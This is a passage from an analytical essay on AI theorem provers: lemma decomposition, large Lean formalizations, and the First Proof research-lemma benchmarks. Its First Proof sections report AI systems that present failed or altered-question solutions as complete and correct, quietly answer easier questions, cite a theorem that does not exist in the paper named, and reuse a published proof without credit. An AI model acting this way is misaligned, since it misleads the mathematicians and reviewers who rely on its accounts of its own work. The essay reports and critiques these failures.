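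The gap can also be very large for a strong model. Kung and colleagues found that 4.6 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's single tries succeeded on 30 olympiad-style problems in Lean. With 128 tries at each problem, it solved 20 percent of them, whereas it would be expected to solve 99.8 percent if the tries were independent and every problem had the same 4.6 percent chance.

When retries all fail, the shared cause can differ from case to case. In the experiment by Kung and colleagues, the figure stayed at 20 percent even when the model was given a correct informal proof, so its main difficulty was writing long proofs in Lean. *Planning to Hammer* (2026) describes eight attempts by GPT-5.2 at one proof about graphs. All eight used the same strategy as the human proof and failed on the details, which required about ten further lemmas. If the strategy had been wrong, eight attempts would have been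 little better than one.

Sometimes the AI does seem to lack an idea. In *Goedel-Architect*, Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied nine competition problems that their prover had failed to solve in 4 to 12 full runs each. When they gave it informal proofs written by a stronger model, it solved all nine in a similar number of runs. They chose these problems because the prover had failed on them, and they can't rule out that many more runs would have worked without the proofs. Still, the informal proofs helped more than several additional runs did.

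### Plans that cannot work

So far we have assumed that the plan is workable, meaning that every lemma is true and within reach. Suppose instead that only a share q of an AI's plans are workable. If the plans are independent, the AI needs to go through about 1/q plans on average to find a workable one. A plan with 29 easy lemmas and one false one takes about 68 tries if the AI gives up on a lemma after ten. If one plan in a hundred is workable, 99 bad plans like this one take about 6,700 tries, compared with 60 for the good one.

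Giving up after ten tries limits the effort spent on bad plans, but it also discards good plans that contain a hard lemma. Suppose a lemma has an even chance of being true, and that if it is true, each try has a 1 percent chance of proving it. After 100 failures, there is still a 27 percent chance that the lemma is true. If the chance per try is only 0.01 percent, that figure is 49.7 percent, so 100 failures give almost no evidence that the lemma is false.

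AI models make both mistakes. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, observed that when models met a difficult step in a research problem, they tended to switch to an entirely different strategy and didn't stay with any plan for long enough. The models could not tell a fixable error from a flawed approach. Chung and colleagues warn that provers that keep dividing a hard lemma into smaller ones can make the opposite mistake and loop on a dead end.

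A counterexample can quickly show that a lemma is false, but it can't identify a lemma that is true but too hard to prove. Minsky already recommended checking whether proposed lemmas are true before trying to prove them, for instance by measuring a few drawings in geometry. Chung and colleagues' prover disproved at least one of its own proposed lemmas on 292 of 672 Putnam problems. One false lemma was that every non-decreasing function f from whole numbers to whole numbers with f(ab) = f(a)f(b) is a power function such as n². The function that is always 0 is a counterexample, and adding the condition f(1) = 1 repaired the lemma. In the Fermat project, agents usually checked statements before anyone tried to prove them, which caught several false ones early.

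Researchers can measure p by running a prover many times on the same lemma, but q is harder to measure. The best evidence for competition problems comes from Chung and colleagues, whose prover completed 29.8 percent of the 672 problems with its first plan. On these problems q is at least that high, since some of the plans it didn't complete may have been workable. With up to 16 rounds of revision, the prover completed 75.6 percent, and each doubling of the number of rounds added a roughly constant amount. But a revised plan keeps the lemmas already proved, so the rounds aren't independent draws, and 1/q is a poor guide to how many are needed.

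There is no comparable figure for research problems. An and colleagues' system solved 5 of 18 research projects, but the failures could have come from bad plans or from good plans with lemmas that were too hard.

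## How AI provers split a theorem into smaller goals

Most AI provers that plan their own proofs work in much the same way. A language model writes an informal proof and turns it into a sketch, a formal outline whose subgoals have no proofs yet. The prover tries to prove each subgoal, then uses Lean's error messages to repair the parts that failed or starts again with a new sketch.

### One problem, from sketch to proof

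*Hilbert* (2025), which describes a prover of that name, includes a problem from a 2002 American school contest. The task is to prove that if n is a positive whole number and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is a whole number, then n = 42.

The ordinary proof starts by adding the first three fractions, which gives 41/42. If the whole sum is k, multiplying by 42n gives 41n + 42 = 42nk. The left side is positive, so k is not 0. If k were 2 or more, the right side would be at least 84n, which is more than 41n + 42 for every positive n. So k = 1, which gives n = 42.

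A sketch of the second half could look like this in Lean:

```
theorem second_half (n k : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n)
    (h : 41 * n + 42 = k * (42 * n)) : n = 42 := by
  have hk : k = 1 := by
    sorry
  rw [hk] at h
  omega
```

The "have" line sets the subgoal k = 1, and "sorry" marks the missing proof. The last two lines substitute k = 1 into the equation and finish the proof with omega, an automatic tool for simple arithmetic. Lean accepts the gap with a warning and checks everything else, so it confirms that n = 42 follows from k = 1 before anyone has proved k = 1.

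Next the prover works on the subgoal. If it only tries omega again, the attempt fails because the equation multiplies two unknowns, k and n, and omega can't handle such products. Lean reports that the goal is still open. The model can then treat k = 0 and k ≥ 2 separately and add the inequality 42nk ≥ 84n for the second case. If that failed too, it could turn the two cases into separate subgoals, or return to the ordinary proof and look for a different outline.

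Hilbert solved this problem, which takes a person a few minutes, with one layer of subgoals. An earlier prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had failed to solve it in 8,196 tries. The two systems use different models, so the division into subgoals may not be the only reason Hilbert succeeded.

### From small gaps to general-purpose agents

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) used this procedure with Isabelle, another proof checker. A person or a language model drafts an informal proof, a language model turns the draft into a sketch, and a traditional automated prover fills the gaps. The draft may contain mistakes, as long as it leads to a useful sketch. One of the paper's examples is the inequality 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. A sketch could use the identity 28a² − 10a + 1 = (5a − 1)² + 3a². The identity is the useful part of the sketch, because the remaining steps, multiplying out the right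 side and showing that it can't be negative, are routine.

Later systems trained language models to fill the gaps as well. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), a general model divided theorems into subgoals. A specialized prover then trained on the proofs of the solved subgoals, together with the general model's reasoning. It solved 88.9 percent of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition-level statements, but only 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which draws on the much harder Putnam competition.

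A prover that writes a whole proof in one piece may have to throw away good work when Lean finds an error. *Seed-Prover* (2025) avoids this by stating every lemma separately. The prover can keep the lemmas it has proved, see which ones are missing, and combine lemmas from different attempts. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) adds a model trained to turn ordinary proofs into sketches. This version of the prover calls Lean one lemma at a time, whereas some older provers called it after every step and others only once, with the complete proof.

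DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved about 7 percent of PutnamBench in April 2025, and in 2026 the prover by Chung and colleagues solved 75.6 percent of a slightly larger version. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's prover solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. Some of this improvement comes from better models, so the experiment by Kung and colleagues, which used the same model throughout, is better evidence about the effect of splitting theorems into smaller goals.

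A prover no longer has to be a specialized model. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem ran on a general-purpose model and decided for themselves when to split a statement.

### How subgoals go wrong

A subgoal can be false even when the informal step behind it is right. In the problem about n = 42, the first half of the proof needs the subgoal that the four fractions add up to (41n + 42)/(42n). A careless sketch might state this for whole numbers. Lean rounds whole-number division down, so 1/2, 1/3 and 1/7 all become 0. For n = 2, the left side is then 0, while the right side, 124/84, rounds down to 1. Stating the subgoal for fractions fixes this, but a prover that never tests its subgoals could use up its whole budget trying to prove a false statement like this one.

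Lean also accepts a subgoal that is as hard as the theorem, because it checks that the subgoals imply the theorem, not that they are easier to prove. One lemma in Hilbert's proof assumes that every k satisfying the equation equals 1, and concludes that a particular k satisfying it equals 1. This did no harm, because the prover also proved the assumption. But a model can write a sketch whose only subgoal is the theorem restated, and Lean will accept that too. The prover itself then has to detect that the sketch has made no progress.

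Missing definitions are rarely a problem in competitions, since Lean's library already defines fractions, polynomials and most other objects that contestants need. In research, an agent may be unable even to state a lemma until someone has defined the objects in it. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests of AI provers supply both the statement and the library it relies on, whereas a large formalization requires building much of that library first.

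Lean can't check whether a definition or statement means what its author intended, so a valid proof of a misstated lemma can be useless for the theorem. In a small test by Nie and colleagues, only six of ten translations from the mathematical literature into Lean were correct without review. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which only about 43 percent of the statements that an AI had formalized and proved were faithful to the originals.

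These problems get worse as projects grow. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *LeanMarathon* that long formalizations fail because of their scale as well as their hard lemmas. Statements drift from their original meaning, and a repair in one place can damage work elsewhere.

### When the literature supplies the plan

A published proof removes much of the guesswork from splitting a theorem into smaller goals. Chen and colleagues give the example of the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019 after it had been open for nearly thirty years. Two strings of n zeros and ones are neighbours if they differ in exactly one place. Huang showed that in any set containing more than half of all such strings, some string has at least √n neighbours within the set. For n = 4, this means that any nine of the 16 strings include one with at least two neighbours among the nine.

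The proof uses a matrix with one row and one column for each string. The sketch by Chen and colleagues derives the theorem from four lemmas, which amount to the following:

- The matrix has 1 or −1 where the two strings are neighbours, and 0 everywhere else.
- With Huang's choice of signs, half of its eigenvalues are √n and the other half are −√n.
- If we keep only the rows and columns for a set of more than half the strings, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n. This follows from a theorem of Cauchy.
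- The largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at most the largest number of neighbours that any string has within the set.

The proof of the last lemma uses an eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue λ. If v is the eigenvector's entry of greatest absolute value, then λv is a sum of other entries, with plus or minus signs, one for each neighbour of the string that v belongs to. None of these entries is larger in absolute value than v, so λ is at most the number of neighbours. A strong contestant who knows what eigenvalues are could find this argument, and Cauchy's theorem is in textbooks. The hard part was thinking of the matrix and its signs, which the sketch takes from Huang's paper.

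Prove2Me, the platform that Chen and colleagues built, accepts such a sketch before anyone has proved the lemmas. Other agents can then prove a lemma, disprove it or divide it further. Prove2Me stores every statement separately from its proofs, so an agent can use a lemma without waiting for its proof. If agents instead filled the gaps in a shared set of files, Lean would have to recheck whatever depended on each change, and agents working on the same file would get in each other's way.

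People check only the main theorem, its definitions and a few milestones. An agent that hasn't seen the original translates the Lean statements back into ordinary mathematics so that people can compare the two. Nobody has to read the lemmas that agents add in between, so machines can try out different ways to split the theorem with much less human work.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Dozens of agents used this platform to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They worked under one researcher, Tianyi Peng, whose group had developed the platform. According to Anthropic, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics. Peng occasionally suggested priorities, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority." The agents wrote the intermediate statements, reviewed each other's work and proved the statements. They followed a published exposition of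 Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof and adapted 106 files from earlier Lean projects.

The AI provers took the large steps from the literature but had to divide them much more finely. Wiles's proof runs to 129 pages, while the formal proof has 29,511 theorems on the platform and about 533,000 small lemmas inside individual proofs. Excluding automatically generated text, that is about 19 lines of Lean per statement. Roughly two in five of the statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, so the number of distinct statements is smaller.

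Lean's library lacked many concepts the proof needs, including modular curves and Néron models, so the agents also had to add them. They saved work by proving several deep theorems only in the special cases the proof uses.

The agents also changed how they divided the theorem as they worked. On the seventh day, the number of proved theorems that counted towards the final one fell because the agents had rearranged the dependency graph. Anthropic's log is a selection of excerpts, so it doesn't show how often they redesigned a part of the proof, but it includes several smaller changes. On the third day, an agent dropped its route to a lemma when another agent showed that the route relied on a false claim, although the lemma might still have been true. On the ninth day, agents found a false statement, corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it, all in less than three hours.

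Reviewers made mistakes too. One approved a false lemma because it had reasoned through a case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma. About an hour and a half before the end, an agent found that it had wrongly cancelled a factor from both sides of an equation between maps, which is like concluding from 2·1 ≡ 2·6 (mod 10) that 1 ≡ 6 (mod 10).

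Once the last open statement was proved, the rest of the proof was finished within seconds, because the agents had already shown that everything else followed from it. The platform had checked each proof separately, so Anthropic then rebuilt the whole tree as a single Lean project to make sure the pieces fit together.

A later experiment removed both the platform and the human direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using a third of the tokens and producing a proof a seventh as long. One agent assigned work to the other 999, and they tracked it in an ordinary shared database. But they began with a list of 59 milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first formalization. They also used a newer model. The experiment is good evidence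 that agents can coordinate without a platform designed for mathematics, but weaker evidence that they can plan, because the milestones and definitions already showed how to divide the proof at the upper levels.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the rotations of a cube, in which combining any two gives another and each has an inverse. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem lists them all. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Engineers and mathematicians at the company directed dozens of AI agents, which formalized the theorem in 24 days. Nie and colleagues note that people needed six years to formalize just one ingredient of the proof, a theorem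 by Walter Feit and John Thompson.

For the classification of finite simple groups, the plan was scattered across decades of literature. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) shows the initial blueprint that the agents received, which had 108 milestones and 139 papers and books. A Chinese news report, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), adds that the system split the work into about 380 tasks. The map of the finished proof lists 100 milestones and 715 papers and books. If these counts are comparable, the agents needed far more of the literature than the blueprint contained, while the number of large steps hardly changed. The finished proof has 2.05 million definitions, theorems and other entries in 43.1 million lines. The average of about 21 lines per entry is close to the figure for Fermat's Last Theorem.

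Nie and colleagues faced the same scattered literature in a separate formalization of major parts of the classification, which took about seven months. Sometimes an agent discovered that it needed another result only when it tried to complete a proof. Two books could also define the same object differently, so lemmas faithful to each did not fit together in Lean. On the theorems the team used for a comparison, working on independent lemmas in parallel made proof construction 4.2 times faster.

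Axiom's project also revealed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 places required a larger departure from the literature. The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. The theorem is true, but its proof was wrong (Cook 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). Huxiu reports that a 1986 proof by John Walter relied on a claim that is false for PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. The repair required a new theorem, which the AI proved with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, using a theory Solomon developed in 1976.

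### How much the agents had to discover

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, welcomed Anthropic's proof as an extraordinary achievement. But he distinguishes checking a known proof from finding new mathematics, according to TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) similarly cautions against treating benchmark theorems, formalization projects and open research problems as levels of a single scale.

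In both large formalizations, the agents started with a theorem already known to be true, the concepts that would lead to a proof, and a rough order in which to use them. The models had probably also learned a good deal about these proofs in training. So neither project shows that an AI could have found the plan for the proof.

The projects show that AI can supply the smaller goals within a proof that the literature often leaves out, though this takes some invention. On the fifth day of the Fermat project, an agent got stuck on a lemma about a curve made of two lines glued together at several points. It found another route using John Milnor's theorem on how to assemble algebraic objects from matching pieces. The argument is short, but few contestants would know the theorem. Many of the steps in these proofs are therefore as short as competition solutions but require knowledge that competitions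 don't.

Repairing the Unbalanced Group Theorem comes closer to discovery, because the published argument failed and someone had to find another. But the mathematicians could be fairly confident that the theorem was true, and they had an older theory to build on.

By November 2026 Axiom had also formalized Faltings' theorem and the Weil conjectures, two other famous results with long proofs. Skill at formalization may also help with new mathematics. Anthropic reports that Claude has formalized many of its recent results while still working on their proofs. Claude seems to use the partial proofs to test its ideas, much as it uses numerical simulations.

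## How models do on lemmas taken from real research

The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem followed a proof that mathematicians already trusted. Asking a model to prove a lemma from new research, without showing it the proof, more directly tests the second claim, that the steps of research are competition-style problems.

### Ordinary lemmas from new papers

Some research lemmas are competition-style problems. Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026), in *LemmaBench*, quote one, from a paper on optimization, that a strong contestant could prove in minutes. The lemma is that if au ≤ b + c log u, where a and c are positive and u ≥ 1, then u is at most the larger of e^(b/c) and 4c²/a². When u ≤ e^(b/c), there is nothing to prove. Otherwise b < c log u, so au < 2c log u. Since log u is always less than √u, this gives au < 2c√u, and dividing by a√u and squaring gives u < 4c²/a².

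Another of their examples is "If F is reciprocal, then G and H are even." Understanding it requires three definitions from elsewhere in the paper: F is reciprocal if F(x) = F(1/x), G(t) = F(e^t), and H(t) = G(t) + 1. Collecting these definitions is more work than the proof, which takes one line: G(−t) = F(1/e^t) = F(e^t) = G(t), and H is also even because it only adds 1 to G.

Peyronnet and colleagues use a language model to read everything in the paper before the lemma and add the definitions and assumptions the lemma needs. They then discard lemmas that still aren't self-contained. About 240 of 376 lemmas from August 2025 remained, but only 120 of 287 from April 2026. The test therefore leaves out a large share of research lemmas, probably including many of those that depend most on a paper's own theory.

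With one try at each lemma, GPT-5 proved 12 percent of the August 2025 lemmas and 30 percent of a set from February 2026. GPT-5.5 proved 41 percent of the April 2026 lemmas. Some of this rise may come from changes to the test. GPT-5 was the best model in the first two rounds, so a new model doesn't explain the jump from 12 to 30 percent. Between those rounds, the team began to discard lemmas that cite earlier work and tightened the check that a lemma can stand alone.

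The scores also depend heavily on which language model grades the proofs. The 41 percent figure comes from GPT-5.5, the strictest of three graders, grading its own proofs. Gemini 3.1 accepted 66 percent of the same proofs. When mathematicians checked 44 proofs that AI graders had accepted in the first round, they confirmed 67 to 83 percent, depending on the model. The team has not published scores for the GPT-6 models.

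RealMath, a benchmark from May 2025, avoided the grading problem by including only results whose answers a computer can check. The newer ArXivMath does the same. Peyronnet and colleagues note that leading models scored about 60 percent on ArXivMath at a time when they scored around 15 percent on lemmas. A model can sometimes get a formula right by working out small cases and guessing the pattern, which wouldn't count as a proof.

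*Gödel Test* (2025), by Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi, tested GPT-5 on five unsolved problems in combinatorial optimization. Feldman and Karbasi expected the problems to be fairly easy. They gave GPT-5 one or two relevant papers for each, but not their own conjectured answers. GPT-5 nearly solved the three easier problems, and its answer to one of them refuted their conjecture. It failed on a problem that required combining results from two papers. On the last problem, it proposed the algorithm they had in mind but could not analyse it.

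### First Proof's ten questions

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). The questions came from fields ranging from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra, and most were lemmas from larger works. The mathematicians had already answered each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but had never put the answer online or mentioned it in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on February 13, about a week after the questions.

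These safeguards were good but not perfect. While choosing the questions, the authors tried about 20 candidates on AI models. They turned off data sharing, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30 days. Hairer's homepage also had a note with a very short sketch of the answer to his question. GPT-5.2 Pro found the note and cited it as if it contained a detailed proof.

Question 4, from Nikhil Srivastava, is one of the easiest to explain. It concerns a way of combining two polynomials of the same degree. For quadratics, x² + a₁x + a₂ and x² + b₁x + b₂ combine to give

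x² + (a₁ + b₁)x + (a₂ + b₂ + a₁b₁/2).

For example, x² − 3x has roots 0 and 3, and x² − 4x has roots 0 and 4. They combine to give x² − 7x + 6, which has roots 1 and 6. The gaps between the roots are 3, 4 and 5. In general, the square of the third gap is the sum of the squares of the first two, as in Pythagoras's theorem.

For higher degrees, the question uses a quantity Φ that measures how crowded the roots are. For each root, one adds up the reciprocals of its differences from the other roots and squares the total, and Φ is the sum of these squares. A quadratic with gap d has Φ = 2/d², so 1/Φ = d²/2. Srivastava asked whether 1/Φ for the combined polynomial is always at least the sum of 1/Φ for the two originals when all their roots are real. For quadratics the two sides are equal. Srivastava and two collaborators had proved the inequality for every degree, as Dimitri Shlyakhtenko had conjectured.

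Before releasing the answers, the authors ran GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think on all ten questions. The best attempts were correct on Questions 9 and 10 and close on Question 5. Tamara Kolda found the AI's method for Question 10 more efficient than her own, then traced its main idea to an existing paper. GPT-5.2 Pro's plan for Question 4 could not work because it never used the fact that the roots are real, and the inequality can fail without that condition.

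In several other failures, the models answered an easier question. Paul Nelson asked for a single function that works in every case, but some attempts used a different function for each case, which was already known to be possible. Lauren Williams asked for a random process that settles into a certain distribution, and ruled out processes whose rules use the distribution's own formula. The best attempt used a standard method whose rules rely on that formula.

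Stronger systems solved more of the questions. OpenAI judged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that an internal model had probably solved Questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. While still in training, the model solved Question 6 and, two days later, Question 4. People helped by sometimes suggesting that it retry a strategy that had looked promising, asking for clearer versions of some proofs after experts had commented, and picking the best of a few attempts for some questions. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a majority of assessors accepted six solutions by Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia.

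### Proofs that are hard to check

The February round had no formal grading, and mathematicians discussed the solutions on a message board. Harvard University reports that AI models together solved at least six of the ten questions, but that some solutions were nearly impossible to check. It was also hard to separate the human share of a solution from the AI's, a problem Williams raised in Scientific American.

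Even experts could be misled for a while. OpenAI first thought its answer to Question 2 was right, then withdrew it. Aletheia gave two solutions to Question 7, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that one was valid and the other had a well-hidden fatal error. A proof checker can settle whether a proof is correct if its library covers the subject. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a project that used OpenAI's proofs of Questions 4 and 6 as the starting point for formalization in Lean. The team chose these two questions partly because they depend mainly on symbolic reasoning and less on finding the right construction.

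Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a cautionary example in *Can a Lightweight Automated AI Pipeline Solve Research-Level Mathematical Problems?* Their system used models such as GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro and had to cite a source for every non-trivial claim. It solved every problem in two sets comparable to a Chinese contest for university students. Within minutes, it also produced solutions to all ten First Proof questions and presented them as correct. The team spent hours checking the solution to one of these, Question 4, and reported it as fully verified.

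But in that solution, the system concludes that the inequality is false. The version of Question 4 in their paper has a product where the original has a sum. With a product, Φ equals 1 for every polynomial of degree 1, so the inequality becomes 1 ≥ 2. The argument is correct for the altered question but has no bearing on the original. Meng and colleagues took the system's confidence as a sign that its other nine solutions were probably right too, but the one they checked doesn't support that.

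### The second and third rounds

For the second round, in June 2026, the organizers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with human proofs of at most eight pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution could pass with a small mathematical gap if the referees would trust an expert to fix it without further review.

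The organizers tested GPT-5.5 Pro on its own, along with three harnesses from university teams. A harness is a program that calls AI models many times to attempt a problem and check the results. The contributors described beforehand how hard their problems were.

| Field | Contributors' account of the difficulty | Systems that passed, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 |
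| Discrete geometry | Fairly quick for a good graduate student who knows a related proof, perhaps years for anyone else | 3 |
| Discrete probability | Hard to judge, since it depends on spotting a connection | 1 |
| Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 |
| Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 |
| Lattice theory | Serious effort by two people over four to five months | 2 (a third produced no answer because of a technical fault) |
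| Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 |
| Matroids | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 |
| Algebraic combinatorics | Not too long once one knows the trick | 3 |
| Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 |

Most of these problems took too long to count as competition-style. Only the topology problem clearly took only hours, although a referee thought that an expert who knew the right papers could also solve the computability problem in that time. The organizers had asked for problems that need a non-standard insight, so the typical lemma in a paper is probably easier. Taken literally, the second claim is false for problems like these. But the argument about AI depends on that claim less than it seems to, because the systems solved several problems well beyond competition difficulty.

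The time mathematicians spent on a problem was also a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. GPT-5.5 Pro solved the lattice problem for $11, while two mathematicians had needed months. No system made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem, which had taken one mathematician the equivalent of a few full working days.

Familiar material helped a great deal. The discrete geometry problem was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently proved after about four years of intermittent work. Three systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's proof, in places line by line and with the same labels, and none gave him proper credit. On the stochastic problem, however, a harness called ProofCouncil found a new argument that proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution. It combined a recent technique for controlling irregular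 terms with a classical argument about random processes, the kind of combination GPT-5 had failed to make in the *Gödel Test*. On the probability problem, the main idea of the human solution was a connection to a well-known conjecture, which no system noticed.

The referees often found that the systems worked out the routine parts in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest step. On the metric geometry problem, GPT-5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, that contains no such theorem. On the stochastic problem, the same model misquoted a result that holds almost everywhere as one that holds everywhere, which removed the main difficulty. These failures fit the earlier calculation about one hard lemma, since a model can write nearly all of a proof and leave most of the difficulty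 unresolved.

The ProofCouncil harness gave passing answers to six problems and GPT-5.5 Pro to five. The harness relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, so its extra success came largely from using the model more. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the harness cost about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for a single query.

In the third round, in October, the proofs could now be up to 12 pages long and each system again had one attempt, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, and that Astra on its own solved seven for $36. Between them, the systems solved all ten. A system built on Kimi K3, which anyone can download, solved none.

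Ten problems are too few to separate systems with similar scores. A system with a 50 percent chance of solving each problem would solve seven or more about 17 percent of the time, so Astra's seven are only weak evidence of progress over GPT-5.5 Pro's five. It would solve nine or more only about 1 percent of the time, so ProofCouncil's result is much harder to explain by luck. The problems and scoring also changed between rounds, and *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the rounds. Still, by October the best system could prove most of the research lemmas that mathematicians chose for this test.

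### What someone has already done

Before a model sees one of these questions, someone has found the lemma, stated it precisely, established the answer and learned that it has a fairly short proof. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge this by describing their experiment as a test of the last and most clearly specified stage of research. They also say that identifying such lemmas as crucial steps in a larger work takes significant effort.

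The lattice problem shows how much finding the right statement can matter. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy worked on a conjecture by Neumann and Zagier in the summer of 2020 and proved a special case. They returned to it in 2023 and realized they could prove something stronger. The AI systems received the stronger statement at the start. It is therefore misleading to compare GPT-5.5 Pro's $11 with all the months Greene and McCoy spent, because part of that time went into discovering what to prove. In the topology problem, Sucharit Sarkar considered the definition of the space the new idea, and answering the question about it took only a few hours.

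Sometimes, though, researchers have the statement before they look for a proof. Shlyakhtenko had already conjectured the inequality in Question 4, so OpenAI's model and Srivastava's team had much the same task. The model still had an advantage, because by then it was known that somebody had settled the question in a few pages.

Stating a question correctly is also hard. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review of the FrontierMath benchmark by its creator, the research group Epoch AI. AI-assisted checks in that review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, which experts had written specifically as tests. A mathematician in the middle of a project may start with a much rougher statement of the question.

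First Proof did withhold the answers to eight of its ten February questions, which ask whether something is true or possible. This is a fairly small obstacle for a system that can recognize a correct proof, since trying to prove both the statement and its negation at most doubles the work. People can lose time here too. Sarkar's team spent two or three hours trying to prove that its space had a certain property, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four systems in the second round also found counterexamples, but the weakest tried to prove the wrong answer to two other problems.

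Knowing that a short proof exists may help more, because it gives the solver a reason to keep going. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on questions without this guarantee. It resolved 2 of 68 open conjectures by Erdős in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and an average of 14 percent of 82 open problems in *OpenProblemBench* (2026), according to AI graders. Experts had failed to solve those problems, so most of the gap may reflect their greater difficulty. A fairer test would mix lemmas that have short proofs with similar-looking statements that don't, without telling the model which are which.

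### The comparison with colleagues

One reply to this objection is that mathematicians also give well-defined questions to colleagues and students, and whoever answers one has contributed to the research, even if someone else thought of the question. Several First Proof contributors judged difficulty by asking what a good graduate student could do. The stochastic problem needed several people because some had the idea for the overall proof and others knew how to obtain the necessary estimates.

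The reply is good as far as the value of the work goes, because an AI that can prove such lemmas can save a mathematician weeks, even if the mathematician supplies the statements. But it doesn't address the third claim, that people or machines can find the division with reasonable effort. Proving supplied lemmas doesn't show this, just as a student who proves every lemma an adviser suggests has not yet shown that they can plan a paper.

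A good colleague who can't complete a proof will usually say so, but in the second round the systems presented many of their unsuccessful solutions as complete. In an article from the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Mohammed Abouzaid said that one of the round's main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". The third round therefore gave negative marks for wrong proofs and zero for problems left blank. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, left five problems blank and solved three of the other five.

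A failed proof can still be useful to an expert. On the problem about von Neumann algebras, ProofCouncil found a workable approach but left serious gaps. Abouzaid and colleagues quote a referee who thought an expert would need two days to a week to repair the proof. The contributors had expected a strong graduate student to need two or three weeks to prove the result from scratch.

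## Where mathematicians say AI has helped them

The organizers of First Proof chose which lemmas the AI systems should prove, but mathematicians can ask an AI for anything in their own work. What they ask for bears on the fourth claim, that proving given statements makes up most of research. Some only ask for help finding the right paper, while others credit an AI with the central idea of a new algorithm.

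### What authors disclose

The largest count is in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026), which covers all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between March 1 and August 20, 2026. The researchers used a language model to extract what each paper's authors said about their use of AI, with a quotation to support every answer. Authors disclosed some use in 3,575 papers, or 11 percent. In 1,712 of these, AI contributed to the mathematics itself, which Jin and colleagues call substantive use. The table shows how common each kind of help was among those 3,575 papers. One paper can count in several rows.

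| Kind of help | Papers, March to August | Share in March | Share in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and formatting | 2,108 | 66% | 59% |
| Code and computation | 1,229 | 39% | 31% |
| Proof construction | 1,225 | 20% | 41% |
| Literature and references | 524 | 13% | 18% |
| Formalization and verification | 427 | 9% | 15% |
| Other research help | 289 | 6% | 11% |
| Other help outside the mathematics | 259 | 10% | 7% |
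| Problem formulation | 146 | 3% | 4% |

The share of all papers that mentioned AI also rose, from 4.75 percent in March to 24.14 percent in August. The share that disclosed substantive use rose from 1.39 to 14.09 percent.

These categories are too coarse to show whether AI supplies steps or ideas. "Proof construction" covers both a two-line lemma and an entire proof. Literature searches count as non-substantive, even if a search finds the theorem that solves the problem. The figures are shares of papers, not of working time, so they don't measure how much of research consists of proving things.

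The counts are rough. They leave out authors who used AI without saying so, and some of the growth may come from greater openness, since a declaration by mathematicians in June called for transparency about AI. People are still checking a sample of the language model's answers. The paper gives the average length of a mathematics paper as both 1.93 pages and more than 100,000 characters, so at least one of the automatic measurements is wrong.

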